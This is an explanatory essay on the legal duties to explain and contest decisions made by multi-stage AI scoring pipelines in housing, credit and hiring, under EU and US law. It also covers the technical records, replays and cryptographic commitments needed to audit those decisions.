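In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 from a right of the individual into a list of conditions under which organizations may decide automatically. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, so the two credit-scoring judgments would keep much of their importance. The Dutch government objected that amendments in the Commission's package went beyond streamlining, and the text was still a proposal when PPC Land reported on the Uber fine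 in August 2026.

### Two newer European duties

The word "solely" weakens Article 22, because a company can avoid the article by meaningfully involving a person in the decision. Two newer provisions apply even when a person takes part.

Under Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, on consumer credit, consumers have rights against the lender whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review. These rights apply from November 20, 2026, through national legislation, because a directive does not directly bind private lenders. Some countries have been slower than others to adopt that legislation. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Wetgevingstoets concept voor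 implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), a letter from the Dutch data protection authority to the finance minister, shows that the Netherlands was still working on a draft decree in April 2026, after the deadline for adopting one.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is broader. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organization bases on output from a high-risk system, such as one used for public benefits, credit scoring or recruitment. The person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

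Article 86 probably already applies, but this is not entirely clear. The Act's general start date was August 2, 2026. Shortly before, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). The postponement covers the chapter that sets out requirements for these systems and the duties of those who build and use them. Article 86 is among the remedies in a later chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2. But the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in the postponed chapter, so an organization could argue that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. That argument is probably weaker, because Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses. Until December 2027, however, people who rely on Article 86 will deal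 with organizations that do not yet have to keep the logs that would help answer their requests.

Article 86 requires the housing office to explain the AI system's role in the decision. The office can do this easily even if no step in the pipeline stated a reason, by saying that the score decided the claim and that nobody reviewed it. Explaining the "main elements of the decision" is harder. If a score above a threshold counts as an element, the office can comply with one line that doesn't help the claimant. If the elements have to be facts about the claimant, the office has to find them by testing, as it would under the GDPR.

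### Three suppliers and no decisive stage

The SCHUFA ruling works well when a single score decides the outcome. Suppose instead that a European lender uses three suppliers in its pipeline. The first runs model A, which turns the applicant's file into a vector. The second scores the vector for risk of default and returns 0.71. The third scores the same vector for unstable income and returns 0.63. A loan officer sees the two scores but not the file, and refuses anyone whose average exceeds 0.65. This applicant's average is 0.67, so the officer refuses the loan.

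Neither score decided the outcome alone. The officer would have approved the loan if either the second or the third supplier had returned a middling 0.50. The average would have been 0.565 with that score from the second supplier and 0.605 with it from the third. The vector did not decide the outcome alone either, because other scoring models might have rated the same numbers differently. All three suppliers can therefore argue that the lender did not draw strongly on their output, while the lender can say that its officer decided.

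The lender has the weakest case against having to explain. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which is not limited to the output of one model. An officer who only compares an average with a threshold is not assessing the application, so the lender has made an automated decision and has to explain it, whatever the suppliers did. Even if the officer had genuinely assessed the application, Article 86 of the AI Act and national laws based on the consumer credit directive would still place the duty on the lender. In the United States, Regulation B also places the duty on the creditor.

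The suppliers have a better argument, because the Court of Justice extended Article 22 to SCHUFA to avoid leaving people with nobody to ask for an explanation, and here people can ask the lender. But the Court was also concerned that the lender would not have the information needed to give one, and that problem is worse with three suppliers than with one.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
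| First supplier | The file, model A, the vector | Both scores, both scoring models |
| Second supplier | The vector, its own model, the 0.71 | The file, model A, the other score |
| Third supplier | The vector, its own model, the 0.63 | The file, model A, the other score |
| Lender | The file, both scores, the rule | All three models |

To find out whether the house moves mattered, someone has to edit the file to show one move, run model A to get a new vector, have both suppliers score it, and average the results. If the scores were 0.58 and 0.62, the average would be 0.60, and the lender would know that the moves had made the difference. None of the four parties can do this alone. The second supplier, the nearest equivalent to SCHUFA, can say which of the 4,096 numbers raised its score but has never seen an address.

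How much the suppliers must help depends on their legal role. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a supplier that handles data only on the lender's instructions must have a contract that obliges it to help the lender, as far as possible, answer people's requests about their data. A supplier that decides why and how it uses the data, as a credit bureau typically does, must answer those requests itself, though it can answer only for its own stage.

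The AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access each must provide, but that duty is among those postponed. Until it takes effect, a lender can give a truthful explanation only if its contracts let it rerun all three stages on an altered file and require each supplier to keep the version of its model that scored the applicant.

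## Discrimination claims when no criterion can be named

In the United States, a job applicant rejected by the vendor's pipeline has no general federal right to an explanation but may have a discrimination claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and it supports two kinds of claim. In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant must prove that the employer intentionally treated them worse because of a protected trait. A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent and applies when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification.

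### Whether a score counts as a reason

Employers rarely admit to bias, so *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) lets a claimant prove intent indirectly. She first shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer turned her down and kept looking or chose someone outside the group. This creates a presumption of discrimination, which the employer can remove by producing evidence of a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. She must then prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination.

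Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the employer doesn't have to persuade the court that its reason was the real one, but the reason must be "clear and reasonably specific" so that the claimant has a fair chance to attack it. "The model gave her a worse score" is clear but hardly specific. Like the housing claimant, this claimant can't rebut a score of 0.71 with evidence about herself.

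The D.C. Circuit's *Figueroa v. Pompeo* (2019) supports her. The State Department had repeatedly passed over a Hispanic diplomat for promotion, and explained that its selection boards had ranked other people higher under its published criteria. The court found this too vague because the Department had not said how the boards applied the criteria to him. The employer in the example has no published criteria to point to. It could reply that it chose the people with the lowest scores and has records proving it applied that rule to everyone. A court might accept that, since employers have long defended decisions with test results.

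Under *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), an employer that offers no adequate reason loses if the court believes the claimant's initial facts. If it offers one, she has to prove discrimination, and showing that the reason is false may not be enough. In that case, a halfway house had fired Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge disbelieved the stated reasons but thought that personal hostility might explain the firing. The Supreme Court held that disbelief allows a finding of discrimination but does not require one. An employer that gives a stock phrase such as "less relevant experience" instead of the score therefore risks a trial if the claimant can show that experience played no part, but it does not automatically lose.

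If the court accepts the score as a reason, she will have great trouble showing pretext, because the score did cause the rejection. She has to argue that the score itself reflected her sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether the employer would have chosen differently if the employee's sex had been different. An expert could change "she" to "he" throughout the application and rerun the pipeline. If the score fell from 0.71 to 0.60, that would look like the kind of difference *Bostock* describes.

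The difficulty is intent, because the employers in *Bostock* knew what they were reacting to and nobody at this company did. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, held that knowing a policy will hurt women is not the same as adopting it for that purpose. She would have a stronger case if the employer had seen the test result and kept using the pipeline, because it would then know that the pipeline responded to sex itself, not merely that women tended to score worse. Whether that knowledge amounts to intent is unsettled.

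### How a vector can carry a trait that nobody named

Even if the employer deleted every applicant's name, sex and date of birth, the rest of the file can still contain clues to sex, such as a women's college, a year away from work or a netball team. Model A learned to represent text by predicting words, and people's circumstances affect the words they use, so its vector of 4,096 numbers can reflect these clues. Model B then learned to score applicants from the employer's past decisions. If managers used to favor men, any pattern in the vector that correlates with sex helps model B reproduce their choices, even without a field for sex.

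This takes up very little of the vector, because sex, recorded as one of two categories, needs only one bit. The clues can also be weak. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method that regulators have used when they lack data on race, estimates it from a surname and an address. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* (2026) cites criticism that the method has high error rates for minorities. That is a good objection to using it as evidence about individuals, but a pipeline can do harm with equally poor guesses. Adding 0.03 to the scores of people it classifies as women is enough to reject any of them who would otherwise have scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

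Removing clues to a protected trait one by one is unreliable. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made the tool neutral to that word but had no guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways.

An investigator can test whether the vector contains information about sex by training a small model to predict sex from the vectors of applicants whose sex is known. But accurate predictions would show only that the information is present. To find out whether model B uses it, the investigator has to change that information in the vector and score the applicant again.

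Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes a way to audit individual decisions for bias in ordinary models with named inputs. The auditor divides the inputs into legitimate qualifications and "protected proxies", meaning protected traits and features closely tied to them. The audit sets the proxies to the advantaged group's values, leaves the qualifications unchanged and scores the person again. If the decision changes, the audit flags it. Barach tested this on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as success in a job application. On average, the proxies raised the advantaged group's scores by 7.5 points and lowered the disadvantaged group's by 8.0. Reviewing the 5% of decisions that the audit ranked highest found 55% of the people the proxies had harmed, compared with 6% for a review guided by group membership.

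These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose decision changes when the proxies do, which is also what the audit measures. The audit also can't detect a proxy that nobody has listed. Correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the legal benchmark, because the supposed qualifications still carried some information about the protected traits. With a vector, the auditor cannot even list the qualifications and proxies separately, since any of the 4,096 numbers may mix a qualification with a trait.

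### Treating the pipeline as one practice

A disparate impact claim works better when the proxy is unnamed, because the claimant doesn't have to prove what anyone intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held them unlawful regardless of the company's motive. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

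A claimant ordinarily has to show that a "particular" employment practice caused the disparity. When the stages of a pipeline pass vectors to each other, she may be unable to say whether model A, model B or the threshold caused it. Under Section 703(k)(1)(B)(i), if she can show that the elements of the process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may analyze the whole process as one practice.

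The official memorandum on the 1991 Act cites *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) as an example. Alabama set a minimum height and a minimum weight for prison guards, and because both were meant to measure strength, a claimant could challenge them together. Models A and B fit the exception more clearly. Alabama could count the women who failed each requirement, but model A rejects nobody and model B can't take an application as input.

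The employer might object that engineers can separate the models, for example by connecting model A to a different scorer. That would show how a new pipeline behaves but would not measure what model A contributed to the old one. The objection is stronger where parts of a pipeline apply readable rules, such as ManpowerGroup's rules on distance and availability. Someone challenging such a system would probably have to treat the distance rule as a separate practice and reserve the exception for the vector ranking.

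In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims against subjective decisions made without stated criteria. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, had sought four promotions, and each time white supervisors used their own judgment to choose a white candidate. The Court reasoned that if subjective decisions were exempt, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding a subjective interview to a discriminatory test. If decisions based on a vector were exempt, an employer could escape *Griggs* just as easily by adding one.

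A pipeline may be easier to challenge than a group of supervisors. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women could not sue together, largely because thousands of managers had each used their own discretion. A pipeline, however, applies the same models and threshold to every applicant until the vendor changes them.

Even after a claimant proves a disparity, the employer can win by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless the claimant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The natural defense is a study showing that low-risk scorers do well in the job. A study showing that the scores match managers' past choices would be much weaker, because those choices may be the source of the bias.

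### Three fair-looking stages

Federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978). They generally treat a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a company whose hiring process has three stages, each of which rejects some of them.

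| | Men passing | Women passing | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 80% | 72% | 0.90 |
| Second stage | 85% | 76% | 0.89 |
| Third stage | 90% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Whole process | 61.2% | 44.3% | 0.72 |

Each stage comfortably meets the guideline, but the whole process does not. The men's overall pass rate is 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.612, and the women's is 0.72 × 0.76 × 0.81 = 0.443. Of every 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 612 men and 443 women get through, when about 490 women would have to pass to meet the guideline. Because the ratios of women's to men's pass rates also multiply, three stages with equal ratios would each need a ratio of about 0.93 to reach 0.80 overall.

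The Uniform Guidelines tell employers to check the whole selection process for adverse impact first and then, if they find it, to examine the components. But a balanced overall result doesn't protect employers from discrimination claims. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency gave a written promotion test that 54% of Black candidates and nearly 80% of white candidates passed. It then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court still let those who had failed the test sue, because Title VII protects individuals and not just groups.

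Nobody could do the stage-by-stage calculation for the vendor's pipeline. Models A and B pass everyone on, so the only pass rate is the one after stage C, which results from the whole pipeline. An auditor can compare men's and women's average scores after model B, but both models contribute to those scores. If three suppliers ran the stages, each might test its own model on its own data, find a modest difference and call the model fair. Only the employer would have the final results, and it would also need to know each applicant's sex to compare men's and women's pass rates.

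### Mobley v. Workday

In the leading American case about automated screening, Derek Mobley sued a vendor, the software company Workday, in 2023 after employers that used its platform had rejected him more than 100 times. Mobley is Black and over 40, and has anxiety and depression. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

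Workday argued that it didn't employ or recruit anyone. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Lin agreed it was not an employment agency, but found that it could be its customers' agent if they had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. The argument that a vendor is an agent succeeds more easily when its software decides more, so it would fit a pipeline in which stage C rejects people without human review.

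On June 22, 2026, Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the latest complaint. Many of the plaintiffs neither lived in California nor applied for jobs there, but she let their claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead because they alleged that Workday built and ran the tools from its headquarters in the state. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that she also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customer was also liable. Under California law, an agent that performs hiring functions can be directly liable for its own discrimination.

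The ruling also covers a proxy claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and survived cancer. She alleges that the tools inferred her disability from signs such as employment gaps and medical leave. Lin had dismissed this claim earlier, but found the new version stronger because it connected the rejections to patterns of leave, treatment and recovery, according to HR Dive. Workday had objected only that the plaintiff lacked permission to add the theory, so the ruling is weak authority on whether such an inference is enough to support a claim. Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants because it went beyond the changes she had allowed to the complaint.

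The plaintiffs still have to prove a disparity, and they can't use Workday's own tests to do so. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege covered the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated the data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A vendor that tests through its lawyers can therefore know about a disparity that claimants must find on their own. In July, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists the orders). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated.

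### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies are abandoning disparate-impact claims, while private claimants pursue them. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcing disparate-impact liability. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to make decisions based on race. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026), the opinion calls for a specific policy tied to a specific disparity. If an agency didn't count a whole pipeline as a policy, it couldn't bring a disparate-impact claim against one. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion doesn't bind courts and leaves room for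 liability where a practice is arbitrary and has no plausible connection to the job.

The law firm AGG notes in *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* that private claims remain available unless courts rule otherwise. Losing agency enforcement still matters, because agencies can demand applicant data before suing and an individual usually can't.

The EEOC may also withdraw the four-fifths rule. It plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, and the National Law Review reports a final rule projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had reached the White House for review by October, and a search found no final rule. Courts could still compare pass rates, since the statutory test doesn't depend on the guidelines. The EEOC (2026)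 has also proposed to stop collecting employers' reports on the race and sex of their workforces. Those reports don't cover rejected applicants, so they would have been only a starting point for challenging a pipeline.

In credit, the CFPB removed the "effects test", the disparate-impact standard for lending, from Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. Under the new official interpretation, reproduced in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, neutral criteria that act as proxies are unlawful only if a lender "designed or applied" them intending to favor or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. A proxy that model B picked up in training, and that nobody noticed, isn't covered by this rule. The interpretation is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps using it. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement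 Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* describes the necessary evidence as emails and other documents showing intentional bias, which a pipeline wouldn't generate.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). A search found no other suit. Even if the plaintiffs win, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule that a court later strikes down, so loan refusals made in the meantime may be hard to challenge.

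The FTC followed on August 7, 2026. It will no longer bring disparate-impact claims, and it lists the four-fifths rule among "suspect" statistical methods. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims and look for intent behind supposedly neutral policies. The FTC argues that judges are experienced at detecting pretext, so honest businesses should not have to defend every statistical gap. That is a serious argument when a manager may be hiding a motive, but it doesn't work for a proxy nobody noticed, because there is no motive to detect.

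Other law still covers some of these cases. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage lenders therefore remain exposed to them. The Act may also reach the housing office, but it has no equivalent of Title VII's clause on inseparable elements, so the claimant would have to argue that the pipeline as a whole is the policy being challenged.

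California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into state law (Berry (2026), *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Illinois also bars employers from using zip codes as a proxy for protected traits in AI tools, but this approach helps only when someone has identified the proxy. California's legislature responded to the federal retreat with a bill that would let the state step up enforcement in lending and housing (Place (2026), *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

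### Danfoss, Meister and the burden of proof

In the European Union, direct discrimination doesn't require intent. The Court of Justice held this in *Dekker* (1990), where an employer had refused to hire a pregnant woman. An EU applicant still needs evidence that the pipeline responded to sex, but doesn't face the American problem of finding somebody who meant it to.

*Danfoss* (1989) made it easier for workers to claim pay discrimination without identifying the criterion responsible. The Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees saw only their total pay and couldn't tell how each criterion had affected it. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system is totally lacking in transparency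 and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate, because otherwise women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay. EU directives have since adopted a similar rule for discrimination at work generally, including hiring, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once the claimant establishes facts that suggest it.

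*Meister* (2012) was brought by a single applicant who had no statistics. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, applied twice for a software job that matched her qualifications, and the company rejected her both times without an interview. She asked whom it had hired and on what criteria. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. National courts could weigh the refusal together with her evident qualifications and the company's failure to interview her.

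The argument for extending *Danfoss* to pipelines is that the applicant faces the same obstacle in a more severe form. A Danfoss employee at least knew that flexibility and training counted. The employer chose to buy the pipeline, holds the results for every applicant and can pay for tests. If the pipeline passes 61.2% of men and 44.3% of women and the employer can't explain the difference, the employer is better placed than any applicant to investigate it.

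Danfoss could meet its burden by revealing how it applied its criteria. This employer has no criteria to reveal, but it could still meet its burden without identifying the cause of the disparity. It could show that equally qualified men and women pass at the same rate, or that the score predicts job performance and no less harmful method would work as well. An employer that can do neither has a poor case for using the score.

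A stronger objection is that applicants for a job can differ widely, whereas *Danfoss* compared people in the same pay grade, who were presumably doing similar work. A gap of 17 percentage points may therefore reflect who applied. Women's pass rates could fall, for instance, because a recruitment campaign drew many women without a required license. If the burden shifted automatically, the employer would have to answer for a gap the campaign caused. A court could reduce this risk by comparing only applicants who meet the advertised requirements, as *Meister* did informally when it gave weight to a matching qualification.

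Opacity alone should not be enough to shift the burden of proof, since a pipeline can be unreadable and still treat men and women alike. *Danfoss* required a disparity as well as opacity. Deciding every unexplained refusal against the decision-maker would go much further, and discrimination law offers little support for that. Where there is a disparity among comparable applicants, however, the case for shifting the burden is at least as good as it was in *Danfoss* in 1989.

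The remaining obstacle is getting evidence. The union in *Danfoss* had pay figures for 157 people, but an applicant has only her rejection letter. She could ask the employer for the pass rates of men and women who met the advertised requirements. Under *Meister*, she has no right to an answer, but a court could count the employer's silence against it.

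## What to record so that a decision can be rerun and tested

An employer or housing office can give an applicant only the records it kept. The tests in earlier sections involved changing one fact in the file, such as the number of house moves, and running the pipeline again. Those tests mean little unless the pipeline first reproduces the original decision from the recorded inputs, a step called a replay. If the replay returns the original score of 0.71 and a refusal, an expert can rely on the results from the altered files. If it returns 0.58, either the pipeline or its inputs have changed, and the office can no longer show how it refused the claim.

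### A record for the housing claim

| Stage | What the office should keep |
|---|---|
| Intake | Each document as received, the text that software extracted from scans, and any data fetched from other databases |
| Model A | The exact version, its instructions, the software and type of chip, any random seed, and the 4,096 numbers |
| Model B | The exact version, any inputs besides the vector, and the score before rounding |
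| Stage C | The threshold, and who set it and when |
| Staff | Who opened the claim, what they saw and changed, and when |
| Letter | The text and the time of sending |

Some of these entries are easy to overlook. If model B returned 0.6504, stage C would refuse the claim, but a record rounded to two decimals would show 0.65, which is not above the threshold. Scanning software may read a rent of 1,900 as 1,090, and finding the error requires both the scan and the extracted text. A random seed is the starting number from which software generates its random choices. Model A makes no random choices when it produces a vector, but a model that writes text usually does.

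*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor needs to know about a system that acts on its own: what it did, in what context, whether it followed a stated policy, who was responsible, and whether anyone could have altered the record. It notes that one missing field can make a policy impossible to check, however long the log is. For example, if the housing scheme requires the office to ask for missing documents before refusing a claim, a log with no field for such requests can't show whether it did. An empty review field may mean that no caseworker reviewed the claim or that nobody recorded the review, so the software should write an explicit entry when a claim passes through without review.

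Their standard is meant for agents that send emails and make payments, and it covers only actions that matter under a policy, "not every latent model state". That is sensible for an agent that leaks a customer's data, since the database query, the email and the approval show what happened. In the housing case, the log would contain a file read, a score and a refusal, but not the vector, which is all that model B received about the claimant. The office can keep that vector without keeping every internal state, because model A computes a vector for each token at each layer and only one of them reaches model B. A workable rule is to keep whatever passes from one stage to the next.

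### What it costs to keep a handoff

The storage needed depends on what one step passes to the next. For example, a model might have 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values, called heads, and 128 numbers in each key and each value. For every token it would store 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers, or 128 KiB at two bytes each, so a file of 10,000 tokens would need about 1.3 GB of cache. One hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 8 KB at the same precision, and the text itself takes about 40 KB.

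| Kept for each claim | One claim | 10,000 claims | 100 million claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | 8 KB | 82 MB | 0.8 TB |
| The text | 40 KB | 400 MB | 4 TB |
| The whole cache | 1.3 GB | 13 TB | 131,000 TB |

The housing office can't reasonably claim that storage is too expensive, since a year's vectors would fit on a cheap memory stick. Even a year's caches would cost about $260 a month to store if storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month. But at that price, a lender with 100 million customers would pay $2.6 million a month to keep one cache for each.

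A large lender could recompute the caches instead of storing them. A text's cache depends only on its tokens and the model, so the lender can store the text and one copy of each model version. A model of this size has about 8 billion parameters and takes up 16 GB, as much space as a dozen caches.

This doesn't work if the sender adds internal steps that no text records. In the method examined in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), the sending model runs 40 such steps before handing over its cache. The lender would have to store the part of the cache those steps produce, about 5 MB for a model of the size above, or be able to repeat the steps exactly. Builders can also reduce storage by compressing the cache. Zhang and Emu cite work in which compressed caches matched or beat full ones on several benchmarks.

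### Why a replay can fail

The most common obstacle to rerunning a decision is a model update. When a vendor retrains model A, the new version encodes information differently in its 4,096-number vectors. The old model B can't use these vectors, so the vendor normally replaces both models. The pipeline that refused the claim can then be rerun only if someone kept the old versions in working order.

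Identical models can also give slightly different results on the same input, because chips round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs billions of additions, and a server may order them differently depending on how many requests it is handling.

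A decision can be replayed exactly when one party controls all the hardware and software. Zhang and Emu ran their models on a single graphics card with fixed software versions, and repeated runs of the same configuration matched bit for bit even though the models chose words at random. A vendor that serves many customers from shared machines may not be able to do this. Small differences between runs are harmless for a score of 0.71, but they matter for a score close to the threshold, such as 0.651. An expert should replay a claim like that many times and report the spread of scores. If half the runs fall below the threshold, the refusal was partly due to chance.

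The office also has to keep the data that the pipeline fetches while it runs. Suppose model A consulted a register of rent arrears, and the landlord has since corrected an entry. A replay that consults the register again will use the corrected entry instead of the one model A received.

Finally, a supplier may refuse to help. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those that several organizations share. Only an organization that governs every agent has "unilateral reach" over the whole system. An office that runs all three stages on its own computers can replay a claim whenever it likes, while one that rents model B depends on its contract, like the lender with three suppliers.

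A stored vector helps the expert find out why a replay failed. If the expert reruns model A and gets a different vector, either model A or the file has changed. If the vector matches but the score doesn't, model B has changed. The expert can also run model B on the stored vector if model A's supplier refuses to cooperate, but testing the effect of the house moves would still require model A.

### Proving that nobody changed the record

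An office that doubts a refusal might alter its records before a hearing. To make such changes detectable, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, propose cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. When stage C refuses the claim, the software takes the whole record m, adds a long random string r, and computes c = H(m, r). H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The office prints c in the refusal letter and keeps m and r. At the hearing it discloses both, and the claimant's expert recomputes c. If anyone had changed a single digit of the vector, the result would not match the letter, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record that gives the same c.

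The random string keeps the record secret until then. Without it, anyone with the hash of a bare two-decimal score could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

The vendor can commit to its models in the same way before it scores anyone. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret values in it, to prove that the committed model turns the stored vector into 0.71 without disclosing the model. The proofs can also cover a large group of decisions. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes logs that let the public verify that every decision followed the same policy. Such logs would expose a vendor who quietly used a newer model for some claimants. Committing to the random seed in advance also helps, because an office that allocates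 apartments by computer lottery could otherwise try seeds until a friend won.

These methods address part of a supplier's objection that disclosure would reveal its secrets, though the supplier still has to produce the proofs. Proving a calculation takes far more computing than performing it, so the method is much more practical for a small scorer like model B than for a language model like model A. A commitment fixes only what the office wrote down, so if the scanning software misread the rent, the record will preserve the wrong figure.

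Protecting a log adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe a tool that checks each action an agent proposes, then writes a signed record linked by hash to the previous one, so deleting a record breaks the chain. Across 1,000 actions, the tool added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They tested their own software, but an ordinary office system could be much slower and still be acceptable.

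Where several suppliers share a pipeline, each may hold only part of the record, and Nian and colleagues list how to combine these parts as an open problem. As a modest step, each supplier could sign its model version and the hashes of what it received and sent. An auditor could then check whether the second supplier received the same vector that the first one sent.

Reconstructing lost records is a poor substitute for keeping them. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian and colleagues) describes a method that marks each agent's choice of words, so that a failure can be traced to an agent even after the agents' names are gone from the transcript. It found the responsible agent much more often than the methods it was compared with, but still only 21% to 24% of the time, and it works only on text.

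### Swapping one person's vector for another's

A stored handoff also lets an expert find out how much it mattered. Researchers often report that a language model does better after receiving another model's cache, and it is natural to assume that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. Zhang and Emu tested this by changing the message and nothing else. The receiving model answered each question with no message, with the message that the sender had produced for that question, and with messages that the sender had produced for four other questions of similar length. If U is the share of correct answers, the total gain splits exactly into two parts:

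U(own) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(own) − U(other)]

The first part survives the swap, so it can't depend on the content of the particular case. The second part does.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen3-4B gained 15.00 percentage points from receiving a message. Of that gain, 8.33 points remained after the swap and 6.67 came from the question's own content. The experiment covered 60 problems in one run, so 15 points is nine problems, and the 95% interval for the 6.67 points ran from 0.42 to 12.50. With the larger Qwen3-8B, 8.13 points of a 10-point gain remained after the swap. On easier school mathematics, the 4B model's total change of −1.00 point combined a loss of 6.17 points from receiving any message with a gain of 5.17 from receiving the right one.

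*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme pattern in existing methods. Across five combinations of method and test, replacing each message with one from an unrelated question changed accuracy by at most 0.60 points, even where communication had added 15.44 points. Much of the gain apparently came from adding a connection, regardless of what passed through it. Wu and colleagues then built a channel in which the content did matter. On a general knowledge test, a small receiving model scored 78.04% with the right message, 36.40% with the wrong one and 37.45% with none. So a handoff between stages doesn't show that the next stage uses what it receives, and someone has to test each pipeline.

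A tribunal would have good reason to worry if replacing the claimant's data with someone else's barely changed the decision, because the office would struggle to argue that it had considered the claimant's evidence.

The swap is uninformative for the housing pipeline as first set out. Model B receives nothing except the vector, so a neighbor's vector would simply produce the neighbor's score. Suppose instead that model B also receives the household size, income and savings from the application form, much as Nubank's model uses some named features alongside its learned vector. The tribunal's expert could then proceed as follows:

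1. Give model B the claimant's stored vector and form entries, and check that it returns 0.71.
2. Keep the form entries, substitute the vectors of 500 other claimants one at a time, and average the scores.
3. Restore the claimant's own vector and check that the score returns to 0.71.

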